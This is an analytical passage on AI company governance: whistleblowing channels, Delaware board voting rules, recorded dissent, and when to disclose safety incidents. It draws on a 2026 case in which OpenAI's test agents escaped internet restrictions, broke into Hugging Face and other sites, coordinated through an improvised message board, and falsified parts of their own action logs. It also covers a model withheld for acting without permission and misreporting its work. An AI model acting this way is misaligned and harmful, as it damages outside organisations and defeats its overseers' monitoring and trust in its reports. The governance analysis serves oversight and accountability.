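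Peck lost, but he got a reasoned technical answer from people who had not made the original decision, and the public could read both sides. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises its staff as much in its published policy. But the programme's panel can only recommend, and the person who decides may run the office whose decision is in dispute. The agency's five commissioners, its nearest equivalent to a board, do not normally hear the appeal.

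Staff may also avoid the procedure for fear that it will hurt their careers. In a 2018 NRC study of reprisals and chilling effects among its own staff, some of those who had formally disagreed with the agency believed that their careers had suffered for it. This does not prove that anyone punished them, since people who miss a promotion rarely learn the real reason. But colleagues decide whether to speak up based on what they believe happened, so even a mistaken belief can keep them quiet.

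An AI developer could not copy the programme as it stands, because the developer might release several models in 14 months, and the one in dispute would be obsolete before the appeal was over. But most of the useful parts do not depend on the slow timetable. A company could attach written objections to the document that authorises a release, let the objector suggest one of the reviewers, and send appeals to someone who did not make the decision. Three reviewers could probably work out in a week whether the company was monitoring its tests properly.

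### The emails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A New York Times investigation reported this exchange in September 2026, and DT Next republished it as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

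The warning is well documented, because the newspaper's reporters saw the messages. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes only from the employees, who spoke anonymously. They also said that colleagues had been raising similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security reports seriously, had internal channels for safety issues and was strengthening security in research and testing. His published comments did not address the emails.

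The public does not know whether the employees used the formal channel, and using it might not have made any difference. Compliance would have asked whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. Because the executives had read the warning and made their choice, Compliance could have closed the case without breaking any rule. It could also have sent the warning to the Safety and Security Committee, but it had no obligation to. According to the employees, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily decisions about security, and Sam Altman was not closely involved. Altman was the only executive who could have overruled all the others, and he may never have heard about the problem.

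A panel like the NRC's would instead have had to decide whether the monitoring was good enough, which doesn't depend on the release date. The date may be a reason to accept a risk, but somebody first has to find out how large the risk is.

The executives reportedly answered the employees by talking about the schedule, not about whether the monitoring was adequate. That would have been a poor answer even if nothing had gone wrong. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and the public mostly learns about those that came before a disaster, so it would be unfair to blame these executives too much in hindsight if they had looked into the monitoring and wrongly concluded that it was adequate.

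There is some evidence that better monitoring would have helped, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented the break-in. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. OpenAI has since installed a new monitoring system. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Mint, reports that this system raised the alarm within 15 minutes when an agent slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions in September. A review of past records found other unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed at the time.

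Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had similar experiences. In the investigation that DT Next republished, researchers at the security company Hacktron said OpenAI at first objected to how they had broken into its systems. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, reported a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme, but his report reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, all of whom were helpful.

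### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

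Jain gave more detail in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, whose story Mint reprinted. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up too easily.

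The public record does not show who made the decision. Mint reports only that the company decided, and Jain's published comments do not identify a person or a committee. The Mint story, the CBS News story and the Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, do not mention the board, the safety committee or the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's usual rules, Altman or someone he had designated would have made the decision, unless the safety committee stepped in. The committee may still have been involved, since the public did not learn of its earlier delays until its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about them.

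In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. He objects to the lack of any outside authority. Staff face a further problem, because if they do not know who stopped this model, they will not know whom to persuade about the next one.

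The decision shows that researchers' findings can stop a release at OpenAI, even one planned for the following month. The timing was also bad for the company, because its annual developer conference, where it had often launched products, was the next day. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI listens to dissent, since none of these reports describes anyone arguing for the release. The company was also under unusual pressure, having paused training on its most capable models the week before, after a summer of embarrassing incidents. Altman had also just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development.

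Pressure may be the main reason why these researchers succeeded and the two employees who wrote the emails did not, but the researchers' concern was also easier to quantify. They could compare the model's test results with its predecessor's on qualities that OpenAI had already decided to measure, whereas the employees were complaining that something was missing. A release also needs somebody's approval, so those who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra had to show that it was good enough. A test that is already running continues until somebody stops it, so the employees had to persuade busy executives to interrupt it.

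The Business Times quoted Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Yet many of the incidents that became public in 2026 involved internal models that the company never meant to release, and the trouble that summer arose before OpenAI's strictest check, which comes at release.

### Signs that a channel is failing

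A simple way to test a reporting channel is to trace where a complaint about each senior executive would go. If it would go to that executive or someone who reports to them, the channel fails in the cases where staff need it most. AIWI found no separate route in OpenAI's policy for complaints about senior leaders, although California's law on advanced AI calls for one. Anthropic's rule on complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer looks better, but it does not specify which director receives them. Two of the directors are Dario Amodei, who makes the final decisions together with that officer, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. In 2024 an employee describing the system online named Daniela Amodei as the board's contact for such reports. The company could fix this by naming a director who is not an executive to receive these complaints.

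Staff can always bypass formal channels and write directly to board members. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, sent them a memo about security before the company dismissed him. He and OpenAI disagree about the reasons for his dismissal. Few people are likely to risk writing to the board unless a rule protects those who do.

Another bad sign is that the company doesn't have to reply to the person who raised the concern. Without a reply, that person cannot tell whether someone investigated and disagreed or nobody read the report. A useful reply includes what the company checked, what it found and who made the decision. Companies often have good reason to say little after a misconduct case, because the outcome involves a colleague's private affairs. That seldom applies to a concern about a model, although the company may have to leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

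The reply also has to come in time to be acted on. An employee who had filed a misconduct report on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to its tests, would have been due an update by 27 July, six days after the company publicly disclosed the break-in. Thirty days would have been fast enough for the emails about monitoring, which the employees sent months ahead. Staff who report a danger that is already unfolding need someone who can answer the same day and has the authority to stop the test.

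Directors should also worry if they see only summaries. Anthropic is right to include unsubstantiated reports in the board's quarterly update, because otherwise an executive could keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to report regularly to the board. Even with regular updates, directors can't judge whether the investigators were right if they learn only that staff made three reports and the company substantiated none. Each quarter, directors could choose a few of the original reports to read and talk to the people who wrote them without a manager present. This would take a few hours, and directors would learn more from it than from the number of complaints or the share substantiated.

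A low number of complaints may only mean that people have stopped using the channel. Wardle got his report to the right engineers because he had friends at OpenAI. If employees also rely on personal contacts, a new recruit who notices something odd may not get a hearing. AIWI says it has evidence that many people at AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. It also warns that reporting internally may be risky, citing research in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had done so. That figure does not show that reporting externally is safer, because most people probably raise a problem at work before they take it anywhere else. A company can easily find out whether its staff know about the channel by asking a random sample where they would take a concern about their boss's boss.

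## How a board vote divides and how dissent is recorded

Once a safety dispute reaches the board, company law determines how much one dissenting director can do. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so the same statute applies to them, although each can use its charter or bylaws to replace many of the statute's default rules.

### Counting the votes

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, a board meeting needs a quorum, normally a majority of all the seats, and a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. On a seven-seat board, four directors make a quorum, and if four or five attend, three votes are enough to pass a motion. A company can require more votes, or lower the quorum to as little as a third of the seats. Directors can take part by phone, but unlike stockholders they cannot send someone else to vote for them.

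Empty seats still count when calculating how many directors make a quorum. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the only remaining director on a company's three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and given himself a salary of $150,000 a year. A Delaware court found that one director could not validly do either, at a meeting or by signing a document on his own.

A motion needs a majority of the directors present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. Suppose all seven directors attend, three vote to disclose an incident, two vote against and two abstain. The motion fails because it needed four votes. If the two who abstained had left before the vote, five would have remained and the motion would have passed 3–2. A director who wants to stay neutral can therefore do so by leaving, provided the meeting still has a quorum.

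Directors with a conflict of interest often recuse themselves, taking no part in the decision. Delaware's rules on conflicts mainly cover deals between the company and either a director or another business in which a director has an interest. The conflicted director can count towards the quorum, and the deal is safe from most legal challenges if a majority of the other directors, knowing the facts, approve it in good faith.

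Deciding whether to tell the public about a dangerous model is not a deal of this kind. Even if a board used the same test, a founder whose wealth is in the company's shares would not be disqualified, because benefits that all stockholders share don't count. It is less clear how the test would apply to the two OpenAI directors whose own companies are large customers. A board that wants directors with such interests to step aside from safety votes needs to write its own rule.

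### Making the board meet

A board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing, which can be by email. This is convenient for routine business, but one director can prevent it by refusing to sign or not replying. The board then has to meet to make the decision. A director who has signed can also withdraw consent before it takes effect.

This power is limited because the majority can hold the meeting and outvote the objector. The meeting may also be short, and it may come at little notice because section 141 leaves the notice period to the company. But the objector can question managers in front of the other directors. In the experiments on student groups, people who each held different facts could find the best answer only by talking to each other. Directors who approve something by email may each have read only the same management summary.

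A majority can exclude a persistent objector from a decision by delegating it to a committee. The board can give a committee of one or more directors almost all of its powers, except for changing the bylaws and approving matters that the law requires stockholders to vote on. For example, it could put three directors, not including the objector, in charge of disclosing safety incidents. Those three could then act by email whenever they all agreed, because only the committee's members have to give written consent.

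Committees can also make a board more cautious, depending on what they have to vote on. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, according to The Standard. Under the default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree. One objector could therefore stop a release that needed such a committee's approval, but if the committee had to vote to halt a release, one supporter could let it go ahead.

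### Four directors against three

On a board like Anthropic's, a trust elects four directors and stockholders elect three. An early version of Anthropic's prospectus put Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director not yet named in the stockholders' seats, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Nothing public suggests that the two groups vote as blocs, but suppose the trust's four directors want to disclose a safety incident and the other three do not.

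If all seven directors attend, the motion to disclose passes 4–3. If one of the trust's directors is absent, the vote is 3–3, and the motion fails because it needs four of the six directors present. A motion to withhold the information then fails 3–3 as well.

The board has decided nothing, so the result depends on what the company was already going to do. Managers stay silent if that was their plan, and an announcement scheduled for Friday goes out. A chair who asks the directors whether to disclose the incident will therefore get a different result from one who asks whether to cancel Friday's announcement, even though nobody has changed their mind. Silence will usually be the default, because disclosure means someone has to write and publish something. According to The Straits Times, Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, so the person framing the question in such a dispute could be on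 one of the two sides.

The three stockholder-elected directors can also prevent disclosure by leaving the meeting when one of the trust's four directors is absent, because the three directors who remain are one short of a quorum. This does not work when all four of the trust's directors attend.

A vacant seat causes the same problem for longer. After Jay Kreps left, Anthropic's board could have tied even with every director present. Section 223 of the Delaware Code normally lets the remaining directors elected by a class of stock fill a vacancy among that class's directors. Three trust-elected directors could therefore choose a fourth without the other directors' agreement, unless the company's rules provide otherwise.

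Delaware also allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, so a company could break ties by giving one director a second vote. A simpler solution is for the board to set a default in advance. It could resolve that the company will disclose certain kinds of incident within 15 days unless a majority votes to withhold the information. In the example, a 3–3 vote would then lead to disclosure. Directors may also find it easier to agree on a sensible rule when they don't yet know which incident they will be voting on.

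### Seeing the evidence

A director who thinks managers have given the board an incomplete account can ask for the original records. Section 220 gives every director the right to examine company records for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. If the company refuses, the director can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove the purpose is improper. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes the access of a director with a proper purpose as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of other board members. This helps a director whose colleagues have left them off a committee.

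At an AI developer, a director could use this right to read the full results of a safety test, or emails like those in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring. But the director has to suspect there is something to look for, and probably needs help to understand it. A lawsuit to get the records may also end too late to inform the decision, so the right is most useful when the company would rather hand them over than go to court.

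The right belongs to directors, so Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who only observe the board of OpenAI's business, do not have it. Their access to the corporation's records depends largely on what the corporation has agreed to give the Foundation.

Showing the other directors the evidence also affects their legal position. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and advisers. A director who approves a release after reading a reassuring summary is therefore fairly safe, even if the summary was wrong. That director would probably find it harder to claim good faith if a colleague had already circulated test results that contradicted the summary.

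### What a dissent in the minutes does

A director who loses a vote can ask for the minutes to record the dissent. Delaware law explicitly protects directors who do this, but only in a narrow set of cases. Under section 174 of the Delaware Code, directors who wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful dividend or share purchase can be liable for the full amount for six years. A director who dissented can avoid that liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes at the time or immediately afterwards. The section does not cover decisions to release a dangerous AI model or conceal an incident.

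New York puts more pressure on directors to speak up, though again only for certain decisions, such as lending money to directors. State law, as published on the New York State Senate's website, presumes that a director who attended the meeting agreed with the decision, unless the minutes record a dissent or the director delivers one in writing during the meeting or soon after. A director who voted in favour cannot later dissent this way.

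In other kinds of case, Delaware courts generally look at what each director did, so a recorded vote against a decision is good evidence that the director did not approve it. The vote may help the dissenter less if stockholders claim that the board ignored a known danger, because it also shows that the dissenter knew about the danger, and stockholders could ask why the dissenter then let the matter drop. Even so, directors are unlikely to have to pay for an honest mistake, since most large Delaware companies have charters that protect directors from damages for carelessness.

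A written dissent may be more valuable to anyone who later has to work out what the board knew. Stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and the documents that directors received for a decision, though the company can redact irrelevant parts and insist on confidentiality. Company lawyers may therefore prefer minutes that record little more than the vote. A dissenter can still write a page or two and ask the secretary to attach it to the minutes. It should set out the evidence, what the dissenter expects to go wrong and what would change their mind. Writing it before anyone knows the outcome is fairer to the majority, because the dissenter cannot later claim to have predicted more than they did.

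A director who loses a vote is still bound by confidentiality. The duty of loyalty requires directors to keep the company's confidential information private, and board policies often cover the board's discussions too. The dissenter can ask for more records, seek legal advice or try to reopen the decision, and whistleblower laws protect some reports to regulators. Whether a trust-elected director can tell the trustees about a divided vote may depend on the company's agreements with the trust, so the company and the trust should settle this before a dispute arises.

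A director can make the disagreement public by resigning. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose that a director has resigned because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, if its executives know that this was the reason. The company must also file any letter the director sends about the disagreement. These rules now apply to Anthropic.

The directors of a Delaware stock corporation cannot vote a dissenter off the board, because only stockholders can remove a director. If a particular class of stock elected that director, only that class can remove them without cause. The founders therefore could not use their votes to remove, without cause, a director whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected.

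A director in one of the stockholders' seats has less protection. The founders control elections for those seats, and The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations. It also reports that the board will move to staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, so dissenters may be safer in their seats after that change.

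### What unanimity could mean

There appears to be no public record of a divided board vote at an AI developer on whether to disclose a safety problem. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee covered the delays it had requested but not how its members voted, and the well-known 2023 decision by the company's board was about whether Sam Altman should remain its chief executive. The public therefore cannot tell whether directors usually agree or keep their disagreements private.

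Unanimity would be rare if directors made up their minds independently. Suppose each of seven directors has a 60% chance of favouring disclosure, regardless of what the others think. The chances that exactly four, five, six or seven favour it are 29.0%, 26.1%, 13.1% and 2.8%, so a majority favours it 71% of the time. All seven agree, for or against, only 3% of the time (0.6⁷ + 0.4⁷).

| Chance that each director favours disclosure | Majority favours it | Board is unanimous either way |
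|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 3% |
| 80% | 97% | 21% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 48% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 93% |

A board that is always unanimous may be hearing only easy cases. In the bottom row, the evidence is so clear that almost any director would reach the same conclusion. A board would also never divide if disclosure were obviously right in six cases out of ten and obviously wrong in the other four, even though each director would favour disclosure 60% of the time. The 3% figure applies only if directors judge independently, which they don't do when they read the same papers and then discuss them.

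The directors may also have settled their differences before the vote, for example through the kind of early questions that Kolter described. If a director's question leads managers to fix a problem and the board then votes unanimously, the votes alone will not show that the director got the problem fixed.

Unanimous votes are worrying if some directors disagree but keep quiet. A board could check for this by holding an anonymous ballot before the discussion and comparing it with the final vote. If the ballots are often divided but the final votes never are, directors are either changing their minds during the meeting or giving in, and the chair should find out which. A unanimous ballot is more reassuring, although the directors may all have relied on the same misleading summary.

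### Recorded dissent in China

The best evidence on how individual directors vote comes from China. Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to publish any dissent by an independent director, with the director's name and reasons. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers every case from 2004 to 2012. It counts abstentions as dissent because a proposal needed a majority of votes in favour.

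Jiang and colleagues found 859 disputed proposals at 609 meetings, which were about 0.6% of all board meetings. In most cases only one director objected. Dissent is not much more common in Israel, where directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings, according to an earlier study they cited. For seven directors voting independently to agree 98% of the time, each would have to be about 99.7% likely to reach the same answer.

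Not all of this agreement came from easy cases, because directors' votes varied with their own circumstances. Chinese independent directors can serve two three-year terms. When Jiang and colleagues compared directors voting on the same proposal, those in their first term, who might still want managers to support their reappointment, were less likely to object than those in their second. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as having worked for the same employer, were also less likely to object.

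Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found another sign that directors hold back. Of the dissent they studied, 27% came in the 60 days before either the chair or the dissenting director left the board, a period that makes up 4% of an average director's tenure. Dissent was about nine times as frequent in those 60 days as at other times. Directors also dissented more often after the chair who had appointed them had left. In the version published in 2015, they argued that directors feel indebted to whoever appointed them and support that person in return. Trouble at a company could also explain some of the pattern, since people tend to leave troubled companies, and those companies may also make more questionable proposals.

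The two studies disagree about what happens to dissenters afterwards. Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors. Over the next three years, however, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had not dissented. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters became more likely to stop being directors altogether, and estimated that they lost more than 10% of their annual income. According to Jiang and colleagues, one team counted votes, while the other used formal opinions that independent directors issue together. Dissenting may bring some people new offers and end other people's careers as directors.

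In the study by Jiang and colleagues, dissent seldom changed the board's decision, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed. Its main effect was outside the boardroom. In the week of the dissent, the press covered the company more than four times as much as usual. The share price fell roughly 2% to 2.6% more than the market over about three weeks, and banks later lent the company less. The securities regulator almost always investigated.

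Dissenters also had some protection when regulators punished their company. Regulators penalised 44% of the independent directors at punished companies, but Jiang and colleagues estimated that dissenting on a related proposal cut a director's risk to 31%. The evidence for that reduction is fairly weak. A later study, *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, found that Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after regulators had penalised someone in their network of fellow directors for negligence. American directors have less reason to fear penalties, because US regulators rarely pursue outside directors.

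A director's occupation may also affect how likely they are to dissent. Jiang and colleagues found that chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely to dissent and lawyers the most likely. Ma and Khanna found no significant difference for lawyers, so that result may not be reliable. The finding about executives is still a concern for AI developers, which often recruit them as directors. Anthropic's board, for example, includes the chief executive of Novartis.

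### Should AI developers publish their directors' votes?

Publishing votes could discourage directors from voting against each other. In a summary of their research, Khanna and Ma suggested that Chinese boards try harder to resolve conflicts with independent directors before a vote because they would otherwise have to disclose those conflicts. That could mean improving a bad proposal or pressuring the objector, and outsiders would see a unanimous vote in either case.

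Directors of a large AI developer could face intense pressure not to dissent publicly. The Standard reported that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public. If its shares fell by 2%, as Chinese companies' shares did after a dissent, stockholders would lose $30 billion. Anthropic's investors might react less strongly, because many already know that the company worries about its own products. But a director who expected such a loss would have to be very confident to vote publicly against a release.

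The US Federal Reserve provides evidence on how publishing a record of meetings affects the discussion in them. Its interest-rate committee had recorded its meetings for years, but most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993 they learned that the Fed had kept transcripts, and the committee soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to compare what members discussed before and after this change. They expected the change to affect newer members most, because those members still had reputations to build.

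Publication led newer members to come better prepared and use more data when they discussed the economy. But it also led them to join in less when the committee discussed what to do, and to keep closer to the subjects that the chair, Alan Greenspan, talked about. Hansen and his colleagues also measured how much each member influenced what others went on to discuss. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

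The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. Fed officials don't have to worry about their employer's share price, and a five-year delay would be far too long for decisions about AI models that are obsolete within months. But AI developers could still follow the Fed in disclosing votes sooner than discussions. The Fed names dissenting members almost immediately and publishes the full discussion only years later, which lets the public know there was a disagreement while giving members some room to speak freely.

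About a year after each board vote on a major release or disclosure, an AI developer could publish the vote with a short statement of reasons from each side. It could remove details that would help an attacker and keep the discussion private for longer. The delay would give the company time to fix most problems, and investors would probably react less to an argument about an old model. The directors would still have to defend their reasoning to people who knew how the decision had turned out.

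Some outsiders need to know about a divided vote sooner. Anthropic could send the directors' written reasons to the trustees within days, because the trustees may need to replace a director. OpenAI could send its directors' reasons to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices already meet its leaders regularly. Neither step would require the companies to announce the disagreement to investors, so a director who was unsure about a release would have less reason to keep quiet.

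## Deciding whether to disclose a safety problem

When something goes wrong with a model, a company has to decide whom to tell, how soon and how much. OpenAI faced this decision repeatedly in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing (AI models that work on tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is the best-documented case so far because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside reviewers have all published accounts.

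A board deciding whether to disclose a safety problem first needs to know what happened, who is affected and what the law requires. Directors can sensibly argue about what to withhold, and for how long, only after they know these things. Somebody then has to approve the decision.

### What happened, and who knew

Warning signs appeared well before the break-in. On 26 May, agents reached the internet from an environment meant to block access, and an internal team noticed at around that time. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to agents using an improvised message board, but let the test continue. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the leaders who handled another alarm, on 5 July, did not know about the message board. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Two employees had already warned executives that the company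 was not monitoring its newest models properly.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

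On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day it found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

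OpenAI disclosed the break-in within a day of connecting it to its own models, but eight weeks after a team had first seen agents on the internet. Most of the delay occurred because the people who could decide whether to disclose did not yet have the facts.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how much it was at fault. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), uses "should" instead of "could". Neither account establishes that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in, although Constantin (2026) headlined an article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

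OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule did not work well in September, when another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. Someone began reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes of the breach, but the agent kept running for around two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

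### Who needs to know

Hugging Face was the main victim, but others also had an interest in disclosure. On 6 July, five days before the break-in, OpenAI had told the software company JFrog about a flaw that agents had found in one of its products. The product's other users needed a fix too. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents involved in the incident had also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services.

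OpenAI then began searching its records for similar cases and found many. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). OpenAI sends a notice when a model has got round someone's security controls without permission or has made a service less available. It also sends one when it is unsure whether the data a model reached was meant to be public, so a notice does not necessarily mean that a model saw private information.

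It makes sense to warn people before the facts are certain. Suppose a company would spend $2,000 to change its passwords and lose $200,000 if someone used stolen ones. A warning that would prevent the loss is worth sending if the chance that the passwords have been stolen is above 1%. OpenAI was far more certain than that about some organisations but still took weeks to tell them.

In one case, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health website on 18 June. Mediafax reported that OpenAI found this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September. Infobae reported that four Australian agencies received their notices between 10 and 24 September, and that OpenAI published an account on 28 September. No individual patient records were involved. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data at the time, which may explain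 why it took so long to find the case but not why it then waited a month to report it.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before it became public in September but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, according to a Reuters report quoted by Willison. OpenAI said, according to SiliconANGLE, that it had treated the break-in as a security incident, which had an established disclosure procedure. It saw the German case as another example of misalignment, meaning AI behaving in ways its developer did not intend, a kind of problem it had already described in published research.

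When an incident damages a website, the owner has to repair it however the developer classifies the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish a framework. Until a company has such a framework, the team that first classifies an incident may in effect decide whether anyone outside hears about it.

### What the law requires

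Three sets of rules are the most likely to apply to a large developer. Each has its own trigger and deadline.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police |
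| EU AI Act, article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay, which the EU's voluntary code of practice interprets as 2 to 15 days for a first report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US securities rules for listed companies (Form 8-K, item 1.05) | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public |

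SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that deception.

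Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face break-in, so only the fourth kind could apply, and a lawyer could argue either side of whether it does. The test measured hacking ability, and outside reviewers found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. But the falsifications were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the reviewers concluded the models made less effort to avoid detection by people.

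Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He is probably right about the German website, but the Hugging Face case is less clear. If that case was reportable under California's SB 53 and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. If the agents' behaviour in late May was already reportable, the deadline could have passed in June, before the break-in. SB 53 does not define discovery or specify whose knowledge counts. It also exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing.

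Another provision of SB 53 covers models a company never releases. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could alert a regulator to a dangerous research model before an incident, but only if the developer has assessed the model properly.

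In Europe, as Constantin noted, the reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. They apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before that point. OpenAI never intended to release this model. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, so a cautious director would have wanted to report the break-in. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company should make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026, after the break-in.

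The securities rule has applied to Anthropic only since it went public in November 2026. It covers unauthorised events on a company's own systems or conducted through them, so it can apply even when the victim is somebody else. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A listed company that judged an incident material on Monday 20 July would have had to file by Friday 24 July. It could leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety.

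OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before any of these deadlines, counting from 20 July. Most of the later cases probably triggered no legal duty, so the company decides whether to disclose.

### Why careful directors disagree

A director who favours disclosure can start by arguing that people at risk can't protect themselves against something they don't know about. This is a strong reason to tell Hugging Face, JFrog and the Australian agencies, but a much weaker reason to tell everyone. If a private notice lets the affected people protect themselves, public disclosure needs a different justification.

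Disclosing a safety problem could help other developers learn from it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, flew to San Francisco and asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records so that researchers everywhere could study them, Mint reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) supports his request, arguing that incident reporting relies too much on public information. Such information leaves out sensitive records that would help explain what went wrong, such as an agent's written reasoning.

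The same records could also help attackers. They show how the agents got in, and a flaw remains useful to criminals until everyone has installed the fix. The records may also reveal how OpenAI trains its models, which rivals would like to know. Both objections are reasonable, but the security objection is much weaker once the fix is in place. The objection about trade secrets can last for years, and a company can use it to withhold things that are merely embarrassing.

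Directors may also want to wait until they know the facts. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, needed correcting because it described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later OpenAI explained that it had never planned to release that model. By September it had also changed its view of the incident. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first seen the break-in mainly as a security issue and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

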